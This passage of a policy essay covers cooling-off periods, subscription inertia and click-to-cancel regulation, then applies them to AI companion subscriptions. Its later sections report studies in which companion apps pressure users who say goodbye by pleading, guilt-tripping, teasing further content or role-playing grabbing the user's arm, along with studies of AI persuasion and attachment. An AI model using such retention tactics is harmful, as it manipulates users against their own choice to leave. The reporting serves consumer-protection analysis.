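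Hoeppner argues that the cooling-off window can also work against buyers. A seller who knows that customers can withdraw has a reason to secure a commitment strong enough to outlast the window. The seller's methods influence how the customer thinks, and the trouble of withdrawing adds to their effect. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will cancel them, and proposes that the law should treat buyers as having withdrawn unless they confirm the contract.

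One such method is reciprocity, the feeling that one should return a favour. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, which Hoeppner lists among his references, people who had received a soft drink from a stranger later bought about twice as many raffle tickets from him. A concession can work like a favour. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of young offenders to the zoo, and about 17 percent agreed. When the researchers first made a much larger request, which everyone refused, and then asked about the zoo, 50 percent agreed. Hoeppner attributes this mainly to reciprocity, since the person asking appears to have given way. The smaller request also seems more modest after the larger one.

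A salesman can present the withdrawal window in the same way. When a customer hesitates, he stops pressing for a final decision and asks her only to sign, pointing out that she can cancel within ten days. The law already gives her that right, so he gives up nothing by offering what sounds like a concession.

Another method relies on people's wish to act consistently with what they have already done. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked householders to let a team of men spend two hours in their homes listing household products. About 22 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with about 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. Among those who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, 33.3 percent agreed to the visit, which Hoeppner notes was not a significant increase.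 Carrying out an earlier request therefore seems to matter more than only agreeing to it.

Hoeppner cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that some sales organizations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. A buyer who has written out the order herself finds it harder to believe that the salesman talked her into it.

Hoeppner's argument is a prediction from experiments on small favours, and there is little direct evidence from doorstep sales. Submissions to CAANZ claimed that some dealers use the cooling-off period as a marketing tool to make a purchase seem less risky. In The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016), Harrison called this "a conscious sales tactic" that companies build into their training. Neither source measures how common the practice is or how many extra sales it produces.

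Buyers also cancel some of those extra sales. Cancellations were much more common at the Victorian telecommunications company while its staff were reassuring hesitant buyers, and Sovern's sellers reported more of them when they mentioned the right aloud. If the reassurance wins 30 extra customers and six withdraw, the seller keeps 24 he would not otherwise have had, some of whom probably stay through inertia.

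Research on shop returns has found a similar pattern. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, combined the results of 21 papers and found that lenient policies increased purchases more than returns. Larger refunds and less paperwork increased purchases, while accepting a wider range of goods, such as sale items, increased returns.

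These results apply only partly to a legal right of withdrawal. Both a legal right and a voluntary returns policy make buying feel safer, but only the voluntary policy signals that the seller is confident in the products.

Janakiraman and colleagues found that giving customers more time to return goods reduced returns. People may grow attached to what they have at home, or put off the trip to the shop until they forget. A shop that extends its deadline from two weeks to two months may therefore take back fewer jackets, but it cannot tell from its sales records how many customers kept a jacket they still wanted to return.

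## Rules that make cancelling as easy as signing up

A withdrawal period ends within days, but a subscription goes on charging a customer until she cancels it. A customer who loses interest after a year depends on her right to cancel, which some companies make tedious to use. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that several people described immense difficulty cancelling. One consumer told the city about having to cancel a subscription in person, and then cancelling a credit card to stop further payments.

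Easy-cancellation rules aim to remove obstacles to cancelling. Germany and many American states have such rules, and New York City has had one since 1 October 2026. The United States has no national rule in force, although the FTC adopted one in October 2024.

### The federal rule and its defeat

The FTC calls the sales method behind subscriptions a negative option, meaning that the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024) lists the common forms. A book club announces each month's selection and sends it unless the member declines. A water company delivers bottles until the customer tells it to stop, a magazine subscription renews automatically each year, and a free trial turns into a paid plan. The agency's rule on negative options, in place since 1973, covers only the book-club form.

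The 2024 rule would have covered all of them, whether the company sold online, by telephone or face to face. It would have barred sellers from misrepresenting any material fact. Sellers would have had to disclose the important terms before asking for billing details and get the customer's express consent to the recurring charge before making it. They would also have had to offer a simple way to cancel that stopped the charges immediately, was at least as easy as signing up and used the same medium. As McDermott's *FTC Final Negative Option Rule* explains, a company that signed people up online could not have made them talk to a live or virtual representative to cancel.

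Easier cancelling would not have shortened anyone's commitment. The FTC gives the example of a one-year software licence paid for monthly. A customer who cancels in March still owes the rest of the year, and the cancellation only stops the licence from renewing.

The FTC dropped two proposals from the final text and said it would seek further comment on them. One would have stopped companies from pitching discounts to customers who were trying to cancel, unless the customers had agreed to hear them. The other would have required companies to remind customers every year that they were still subscribed, which was the main way the proposed rule would have helped people who had forgotten about a subscription.

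The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two. In her dissent, Melissa Holyoak argued that it exposed a company to penalties for any false claim about a product, just because customers paid for it by subscription. Companies might then abandon automatic renewal, which many customers like. She said she didn't want to sign up and pay again every month she used a streaming service.

Holyoak also criticized the estimate of benefits. For subscriptions sold in person, the upper figure rested partly on complaints from 25 gym customers. The agency assumed that the worst cancellations took three failed attempts of an hour each and cost three unwanted monthly fees. Holyoak fairly objected that 25 people who had chosen to complain were not a representative sample. The calculation may also leave out people who kept paying without thinking about it, since it measures only the harm to people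 who tried to cancel.

A court struck down the rule on procedural grounds. When a proposed FTC rule is likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the agency must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives, so that the public can comment before the rule is final. The FTC estimated a smaller effect and skipped this step. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the administrative judge who heard objections called the estimate "clearly unrealistically low" and found that the cost would exceed $100 million. The FTC acknowledged the judge's finding but issued the rule with only a final analysis.

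An alarm company, the Chamber of Commerce and trade groups for newspapers, advertisers and cable companies challenged the rule. On 8 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit vacated it in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The rule contained a clause meant to save the rest if a court struck down one part, but the judges threw out all of it because the FTC had skipped a required step, which harmed the challengers. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the judges also said they did not endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices. The decision therefore leaves open whether an easy-cancellation rule would be good policy.

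The Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule six days before companies had to comply. The FTC had moved the deadline from 14 May to 14 July, according to Keller and Heckman's *Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2025). Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the judgment brought back the 1973 rule for book clubs and similar plans.

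The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice, the earliest stage of the process. The notice contains no draft text. In it, the agency asks whether the country needs a new rule or whether consumer education, business guidance and enforcement of existing law would be enough, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The public had until 13 April to comment. The agency can now propose a rule or take no further action, as Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains. By September it had announced neither a replacement nor a timetable, according to Mondaq's business briefing *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

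### Amazon Prime and the federal statute

Without the new rule, the FTC relies mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the material terms before taking billing details, to get the customer's express informed consent, and to provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Act doesn't cover face-to-face sales or require cancelling to be as easy as joining. Courts and the parties to settlements have to work out what counts as simple.

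The FTC used the Act in its largest subscription case, against Amazon. It alleged in 2023 that Amazon had enrolled customers in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their clear consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online, and Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give customers a clear way to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel it.

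The FTC won its biggest subscription settlement about two months after the Eighth Circuit vacated its 2024 rule. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) lists other recent settlements, including one of $7.5 million over allegedly hidden ways to cancel and one of $60 million over renewal terms and refunds. The law firm, which won the case against the rule, warns its clients that the agency is already pursuing the same practices under the older statute.

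But suing companies one at a time is slow. Amazon didn't pay until more than two years after the complaint, and a smaller company can reasonably guess that the FTC will never sue it. Under a general rule, every company would have known in advance what it had to build.

### State laws and New York City's rule

About 30 American states now have laws on automatic renewal or easy cancellation. New or amended laws took effect in Colorado, Connecticut, Maine, Maryland and Virginia in 2026. The details vary. New York requires companies to send a renewal notice 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline, while Florida requires it 30 to 60 days before. A company that sells nationally has to track these differences or follow the strictest version everywhere.

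New York City's easy-cancellation rule is the first by an American city. The city received more than 100 complaints about cancelling subscriptions in 2025, and in January 2026 the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ordered its consumer agency to act. The rule requires a cancellation method that is as easy to use as the sign-up method and works through the same medium. A gym that enrols people at its front desk must also let them cancel through a website or by email. Companies may not hang up on callers who want to cancel or mislead them about the consequences. They may offer customers a discount to stay, as long as the offer doesn't obstruct the cancellation.

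In City of New York's *NYC’s “Click to Cancel” rule is now in effect* (2026), the mayor promises that anyone who can sign up with a click can cancel with one. The rule is slightly weaker than that, because a company can make cancelling take five screens if signing up took five.

A company that breaks the rule pays $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. It may also have to refund whatever it charged after the customer first tried to cancel. Suppose a woman stops using a $20-a-month service in January, first tries to cancel in June, and succeeds only in September. She can recover the charges from June onwards, but not the $100 she paid between January and May.

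The rule requires reminders that can help people who have forgotten a subscription, but only for some contracts. Companies must send a notice before renewal if the first paid term lasted a year or more and the next lasts at least six months, and before a free trial of more than a month becomes a paid plan. Someone who pays $12 every month gets no regular reminder, however many years she has been paying, although the company must tell her if the price goes up.

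Banks, licensed alarm companies and some other businesses are exempt. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that supported the rule, forecast that it would save the city's adults up to $162.5 million and at least 600,000 hours a year, or roughly $24 and five minutes each. The few people who get stuck in subscriptions could save much more than that average, but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

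### Germany's cancellation button

Since 1 July 2022, section 312k of Germany's Civil Code has required companies that sell continuing contracts online to put a cancellation button on their websites. The button must say "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. It leads to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract, then press a second button, marked "cancel now", to send the notice. The company must immediately confirm what it received and when the contract will end. The EU later adopted nearly the same two steps for its withdrawal button.

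If a company has no proper cancellation button, a customer may end her contract at any time without notice. This penalty helps an individual more than a fine does, because she can leave without waiting for a regulator. It helps her only if she knows about it and wants to leave.

Consumer associations in Germany checked company websites in the months after the duty to provide a cancellation button began. Many sites had no button, and on others it was hard to find or badly labelled, so the associations sent the companies formal warnings. This suggests that even a clear and technically simple duty needs someone to check compliance. The checks recorded only what was on the websites, so they don't show whether more customers cancelled once the button was there.

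A separate German reform limits how much customers pay if they forget to cancel. Companies used to be able to renew a contract for another full year if the customer missed the deadline. Most consumer contracts made since March 2022 can continue after the first term only if the customer can leave with a month's notice. Someone who remembers to cancel her gym membership three weeks too late now pays about one extra month's fee instead of a year's.

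### When the card expires

The effect of making cancellation easier depends on why people keep subscriptions they no longer want. The best evidence on this comes from the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to give the new expiry date and security code to every company that bills her. If she does nothing, the payment fails and the subscription ends. This reverses the usual default for that month, at a time that has little to do with how she feels about the service.

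Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this event to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, newspapers, home security and retail goods. Their transaction data came from a large card network, ran from August 2017 to December 2021, and covered about 30 percent of the services' subscribers. The data agreement kept the companies' names secret, so the companies appear as A to J. The researchers selected accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, and followed 635,021 subscriptions for about two years.

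In an ordinary month, a service lost about two of every 100 people who had originally signed up. Around the time a card was replaced, it lost about eight a month for two months. The loss is spread over two months because the researchers couldn't date each replacement exactly. All ten services showed the drop, and it was about the same size whether the card was replaced after 6, 12 or 18 months.

People may instead have moved their subscriptions to a different card while they waited for the new one, so the researchers checked whether the accounts stayed in use. Average monthly spending fell from $2,202 to $1,928 in the month of replacement and recovered to $2,114 two months later. Spending on groceries and petrol, which people don't buy by subscription, recovered completely, so most customers had gone back to using the card.

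According to Einav and colleagues, a 2022 study by the Danish competition authority found that subscribers whose payment was rejected were 70 percent more likely to cancel.

Some people who dropped out when their card changed may still have wanted the service, just as one group in the Deakin experiment lost the gamble they had chosen because they didn't send an email. A customer who meant to enter her new card number but never did looks the same in the data as one who was glad to be rid of the service. About 20 percent of all accounts that left a service for two months or more, not just those that left when a card changed, came back within the period studied. The jump in cancellations therefore shows how much the default matters, but it probably overstates how many people had stopped valuing the service.

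### Inattention or the trouble of cancelling

Einav and colleagues built two models of why people stay subscribed. In both, a service's monthly value to a subscriber drifts up or down at random. She signs up when that value is above the price, considering only the current month and not anticipating her own inertia.

In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about whether to keep a service only with probability λ each month, and she cancels if its value to her has fallen below its price. Suppose a service costs $15 a month and its value to her drops from $20 to $10 and stays there. If λ is 0.18, the average estimate across the ten services, she makes between four and five unwanted payments, on average, before she cancels. The researchers assume that everyone thinks about the subscription in the month after their card changes, because the company has to ask for the new details.

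In the switching-cost model, a subscriber to a $15-a-month service thinks about it every month but finds it a nuisance to act. Suppose she would pay $8 to avoid the nuisance. She keeps the service as long as it is worth more than $7 a month to her, because her loss that month is then smaller than the $8 nuisance of cancelling. When her card changes, she has to act to stay subscribed, so she keeps the service only if it is worth more than $23. If its value is between $7 and $23, she does whatever requires no action.

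The researchers then compared a seller's revenue from a group of subscribers over ten years with what it would earn without inertia. They found that inertia raised revenue by 87 percent on average in the inattention model and by 120 percent in the switching-cost model. On the lower estimate, nearly half of a typical service's revenue comes from months after an attentive customer would have cancelled.

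The average hides large differences between companies. These are results from the inattention model:

| Service | Chance of paying attention in a month | Average months subscribed | Average months with full attention | Revenue compared with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 1.14 times |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 2.10 times |
| I | 5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 2.16 times |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 3.30 times |
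| Mean of all ten | 18% | 34.0 | 13.2 | 1.87 times |

The month columns leave out people who would never cancel even with full attention. At service I, these people make up 26 percent of subscribers, and their payments explain why its revenue only doubles although inattentive customers stay fourteen times as long. Service B gains most from inertia even though its customers are more attentive than those of A or I. Almost all of them valued the service at barely more than its price when they signed up, so a small drop in that value meant it was no longer worth the price.

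Both models fit the card data about equally well. Where customers seemed inattentive in one model, they seemed to face high switching costs in the other. The researchers think inattention probably matters more, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They cite studies of Danish mortgages and American drug insurance that compared the two mechanisms directly and found inattention more important. They also cite a consumer survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average person spent more than three times the first estimate.

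The switching-cost estimates support the same conclusion. For three of the services, the nuisance of cancelling would have to be at least three times the average subscriber's initial monthly gain from the service, and the researchers call some of their estimates implausibly large. The model also assumes that a subscriber compares the trouble of cancelling with a single month's loss. A subscriber who thought ahead would compare it with the fees she would save over many months, so it would probably take an even greater nuisance to keep her.

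Inertia may cost some customers more than others. In the sample, 1.4 percent of consumers had used their card to borrow cash, which is expensive and which economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These consumers were less attentive, and inertia raised revenue from them by much more than from other consumers. The researchers found no meaningful differences by neighbourhood demographics.

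### What regular renewal decisions would change

Einav and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of making cancelling alone easier, because their data show only the combined trouble of renewing and cancelling. They instead simulated a rule that would end every subscription at fixed intervals unless the customer chose to renew it, as if her card expired on schedule. Requiring a decision every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48 percent in the switching-cost model.

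Requiring customers to decide every month whether to renew would remove all inertia, because the researchers define the absence of inertia as making that monthly decision. But it would also burden everybody who is happy with the service, which is a version of Holyoak's objection. Losing a film service for a week is harmless, but a customer who forgets to renew her home alarm could suffer a serious loss. The researchers therefore prefer a compromise in which a digital company might have to ask for active renewal only when a customer hasn't used her account for some time.

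These simulations hold prices and the original group of subscribers fixed. A company that lost its inattentive customers might raise its price or offer fewer free trials, and people might sign up more readily if they knew that a forgotten subscription would end by itself. The model also treats anyone who leaves as gone for good, although in the data one in five came back. For both reasons, the true effect on revenue is probably smaller than the estimates.

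*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) reports a field experiment at a European newspaper that varied whether a subscription renewed or ended automatically. Fewer people signed up when it renewed automatically. So some readers foresee that they will forget to cancel, and don't subscribe. The newspaper loses these customers, who miss out on a subscription they might have enjoyed.

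### Gym members who stopped going

The researchers in the card study couldn't see whether people used a service, so they could only infer that people had stopped valuing it. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) measured use directly, with attendance and contract records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

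Monthly members paid a higher fee than annual members in return for the freedom to cancel in any month, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay enrolled beyond one year. The annual contract ended unless the member renewed it, whereas the monthly one continued until she cancelled it. Monthly members who eventually left waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling, which cost them $187 in fees.

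DellaVigna and Malmendier's main explanation is overconfidence. Gym members expected to exercise more than they did, and to cancel promptly if they stopped. Someone who has been meaning to go back to the gym for two months knows she is still a member, but she may put off cancelling because it would mean admitting that she won't return. A cancellation button should help by making the task shorter, but it wouldn't change her belief that she will start again on Monday.

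Drawing a customer's attention to her contract can be enough to make her leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a field experiment in which a mobile phone company tried to keep customers by recommending better-suited plans to some of them. Those customers were more likely to leave than the others, even though cancelling had become no easier. The recommendation presumably made them think about a contract they had been renewing out of habit.

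An experiment in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) offered American adults a data-protection plan and varied how hard it was to refuse. With a plain choice, 11 percent accepted, compared with 26 percent when the screens were mildly manipulative and 42 percent when people had to get through a series of obstacles to decline. Because these people were refusing a new plan, the figures don't show how many subscribers give up halfway through cancelling an old one. But they make it plausible that a process like the one the FTC alleged at Amazon would keep many people who had already decided to leave.

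### Customers who would leave if they thought about it

The evidence suggests that an easy-cancellation rule will help people who have decided to leave. In the switching-cost example, cutting the nuisance of cancelling from $8 to $1 would make the subscriber drop the $15 service once its value to her fell below $14, rather than $7. In the inattention example, the rule would change nothing, because she would still make her four or five unwanted payments even if she could cancel with one click. If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention is the larger problem, companies would keep most of their revenue from inertia even under a perfectly enforced click-to-cancel rule.

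Other measures deal with inattention more directly. Renewal notices prompt the customer to reconsider, but New York City requires them only for longer terms, and people ignored reminders in the experiment with the posted cash claim. Requiring the customer to decide regularly whether to renew does more, because the subscription ends if she does nothing. Britain's subscription regime combines reminders with further chances to withdraw, and the German limit on renewals reduces what a customer pays if she forgets to cancel.

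Whether they make it easier to cancel or draw customers' attention to the subscription, all of these rules are based on the assumption that a customer who considers the subscription and can easily leave will make the right decision for herself. A gym member who last visited two months ago would agree that she should cancel, and so would someone who finds a forgotten charge on her bank statement.

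The woman who subscribed to an AI companion, by contrast, is using it every evening by the tenth day, so a rule that required renewal only for dormant accounts wouldn't apply to her. If her card expired, she would enter the new number the same night. A companion app can also use its conversations to discourage her from leaving, which a rule about the cancellation page doesn't cover.

The models in the card study don't account for what has happened to her. They assume that the value of a service to its subscriber changes by chance from month to month, and that using the service has no effect on it. In the inattention model, an average of 11 percent of subscribers would have stayed for the full ten years even if they had made a fresh decision every month. The study counts these people as unaffected by inertia, which is a reasonable sign of satisfaction with a newspaper or a film service, but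 it would also count the companion subscriber among them.

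## When an AI intervention changes the person before the window closes

The earlier example of a fading sales pitch, like the models in the card study, assumes that using a product doesn't change what it is worth to the buyer. Dropping that assumption shows when a withdrawal window can still protect someone like the companion subscriber. The numbers in the extended example are invented.

As before, the price is $100, the settled value is $60, the pitch adds $60 that halves every day, and the exit cost is $10, so the buyer gains by withdrawing whenever the product is worth less than $90 to her.

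Suppose the product is an AI companion, and talking to it gradually raises its value to her by up to $40. Half of the remaining increase happens every seven days, so talking to it adds $20 in the first week and $10 in the second. Its value to her on day *t*, in dollars, is 60 + 60 × 2^(−*t*) + 40 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/7)). The last column shows the result if half of the remaining increase happens every day instead.

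| Day | Left from the pitch | Added by use | Value to her | Value to her if the gap halves daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $0 | $120 | $120 |
| 1 | $30 | $4 | $94 | $110 |
| 3 | $8 | $10 | $78 | $103 |
| 7 | $0 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| 14 | $0 | $30 | $90 | $100 |
| 28 | $0 | $38 | $98 | $100 |

She would withdraw at any time from about day 1.2 until day 14. If she were reminded on day 3, she would be ready to leave, because leaving would make her about $12 better off. By day 14, she would have nothing to gain by leaving, even with a reminder. Her wish to stay keeps growing after that, so a 30-day window would not help her either.

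If the gap halves daily, the companion gains value to her almost as fast as the effect of the pitch fades. The product is always worth at least the $100 she paid, so she would ignore a reminder on any day. With the other numbers unchanged, there is no period in which she would withdraw if the gap halves in about two and a half days or less.

When the companion adds value every week, an exit cost of about $24 is enough to keep her from ever withdrawing, compared with $40 in the original example. At $20, she would be ready to leave only between about day 2.4 and day 6.7.

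Whether a cooling-off window works therefore depends on how fast the outside influence fades and how fast use changes the person. Researchers have measured rough counterparts of both rates.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The effects of AI persuasion seem to fade much more slowly than those of the invented sales pitch, at least for political opinions, the subject of most measurements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

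In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of these people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. Most of the persuasion had worn off, but the follow-up came too late to show whether this took days or months. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not committed to its analysis in advance.

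*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect shrank by the same percentage each day, about 90 percent of it would have remained on day 3 and 62 to 67 percent on day 14.

The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept fading at the first month's rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, but the later study found about 14 percent. Even so, well over a third of the effect probably remained on day 14, and most of it would have remained at the end of a three-day window.

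This is a problem for withdrawal windows even if the product itself doesn't change the buyer. Suppose the pitch in the original example came from an AI system and lost half its influence in 20 to 24 days, as the one-month results imply if the decline is steady. The buyer would not be ready to withdraw until about the end of the third week, after a 14-day window had closed.

Two smaller studies took measurements at exactly two weeks, and neither found any fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, in an experiment with 400 people, whether a conversation led by AI could make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The measured effect was the same size after 14 days as immediately after the conversation, but the margin of error is wide enough that the effect could have shrunk by almost half.

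In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgments. On the researchers' index of persuasion, the shift was 0.087 straight after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, but judgments also drifted upwards after a neutral conversation. After subtracting that drift, the effect went from 0.107 to 0.128, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group.

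Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and the effect was still present at two months.

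*Science* later issued an expression of concern over errors in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Meagan Phelan, who summarized the notice for the journal's publisher. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected dataset covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The record still lists the 20 percent reduction and its persistence at two months.

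All these studies measured opinions, which may not change in the same way as the wish to keep a product. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the two political persuasion studies, found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to act.

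The only follow-up that involved money found no lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more, on average, than people who had chatted about something neutral. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new £1, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. Withdrawal windows were designed for this kind of temporary increase in willingness to spend, although nobody asked these donors whether they wanted their money back.

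### How quickly people become attached

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and openly interested in a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

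Different kinds of attachment appeared at different speeds. On a scale from "tool" to "friend", people who used the warmer versions placed the AI about 14 points closer to "friend" than people who used the colder ones. The gap was present at the first weekly measurement and then stayed about the same, so it formed well inside a 14-day window.

Sadness when a conversation ended grew more gradually, by an average of 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale and slightly faster with the warmer versions. At that rate, it would rise only about four points in two weeks. The actual rise by day 14 was probably smaller, because most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. For an average user, this looks much closer to the gradual version of the example than to the one in which the gap halves daily.

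The late rise is a reason for caution, though, because people may not notice how attached they are until they face losing the companion. Someone deciding on day 14 whether to withdraw has to imagine that loss, so the decision itself could reveal an attachment they hadn't noticed in ordinary use.

The warm versions also lost appeal over time: people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Part of a companion's early appeal is therefore a temporary influence, and a withdrawal window could in principle let people decide after it fades. But the fading took four weeks, so a 14-day window would close while much of the novelty remained.

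By the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future than those who had used the cold ones. A separate group had only one conversation, and a month later there was no detectable difference between those who had used a warm version and those who had used a cold one. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-month and one-conversation groups, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the wish for a companion grows with use.

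*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) found less uniform effects in a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users.

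*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that attachment grew more among active users than among people who used AI at their ordinary level, but it found no significant rise in self-reported dependency overall. The heaviest users did report a greater increase in discomfort at going without the AI. A withdrawal window may therefore work well enough for most subscribers but fail for the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to need it.

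None of these experiments involved payment or measured whether people would cancel. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and their participants used it for a few minutes on weekdays, less than the companion subscriber who spends long evenings talking. Commercial products could therefore change their users faster.

### Pressure to stay at the moment of goodbye

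A companion can also make leaving harder, because the user leaves a conversation by telling the companion so. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. They ran 200 conversations per app, using an AI model to write the user's side. In each conversation, they exchanged four messages with the app, said goodbye and recorded the reply.

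Five of the six apps pressured users to stay, doing so in 374 of their 1,000 replies, or 37.4 percent. The rate was 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 percent at Talkie, 31 percent at Replika, 26.5 percent at Character.ai and 13.5 percent at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It presents itself as a wellness product and sold no premium extras at the time. The published summary describes the 37 percent as a share of 1,200 goodbyes, but that total includes the 200 from Flourish. Across all six apps, the share was about 31 percent.

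The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading that the companion would suffer, hinting at something interesting still to come, and role-playing a character who grabbed the user's arm. These tactics did not depend on a long relationship, since the apps used them after only four exchanges.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure keeps people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye message and read one of six replies. People who read a neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those who read a reply promising one more thing before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who read a plea that the companion existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

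Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people talking. The hint worked by making them curious, and many of the extra messages were angry complaints. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. Like the buyers who kept quiet to avoid offending a salesman, the polite ones followed the manners of a human conversation.

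The experiment measured how long people kept chatting, not whether they kept a subscription. The same tactics might prolong chats yet reduce subscriptions, since a final experiment found that they made people more inclined to stop using the app. Still, the audit shows that sellers can place an obstacle inside the conversation.

### China's rules on leaving

China has addressed this directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Companion apps are the central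 case, and an ordinary search tool would fall outside the definition.

Article 19 requires providers to offer users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Mayer Brown (2026), writing shortly before the final text appeared, described more detailed rules in the draft. Providers could not obstruct a user who wanted to end a session, and had to stop the service promptly when the user pressed a button or typed a keyword, which would leave the service no opportunity to plead with the user to stay. They also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

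An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy website, describes the measures as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly, but the exit provision only lets a user leave a conversation when she wants to. It doesn't cancel a contract or refund any money. It would have helped the companion subscriber on the second evening if she had wanted to log off and felt too awkward to insist, but by the tenth she no longer wants to log off.

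### Ownership changes buyers too

An obvious reply is that consumer law has always tolerated products that change their buyers. In the mug experiments, owning an object roughly doubled the value people placed on it within a single classroom session. The same effect on a $60 product would add more to its value than the companion adds in weeks of use. Yet few people think this makes the right to return a jacket useless.

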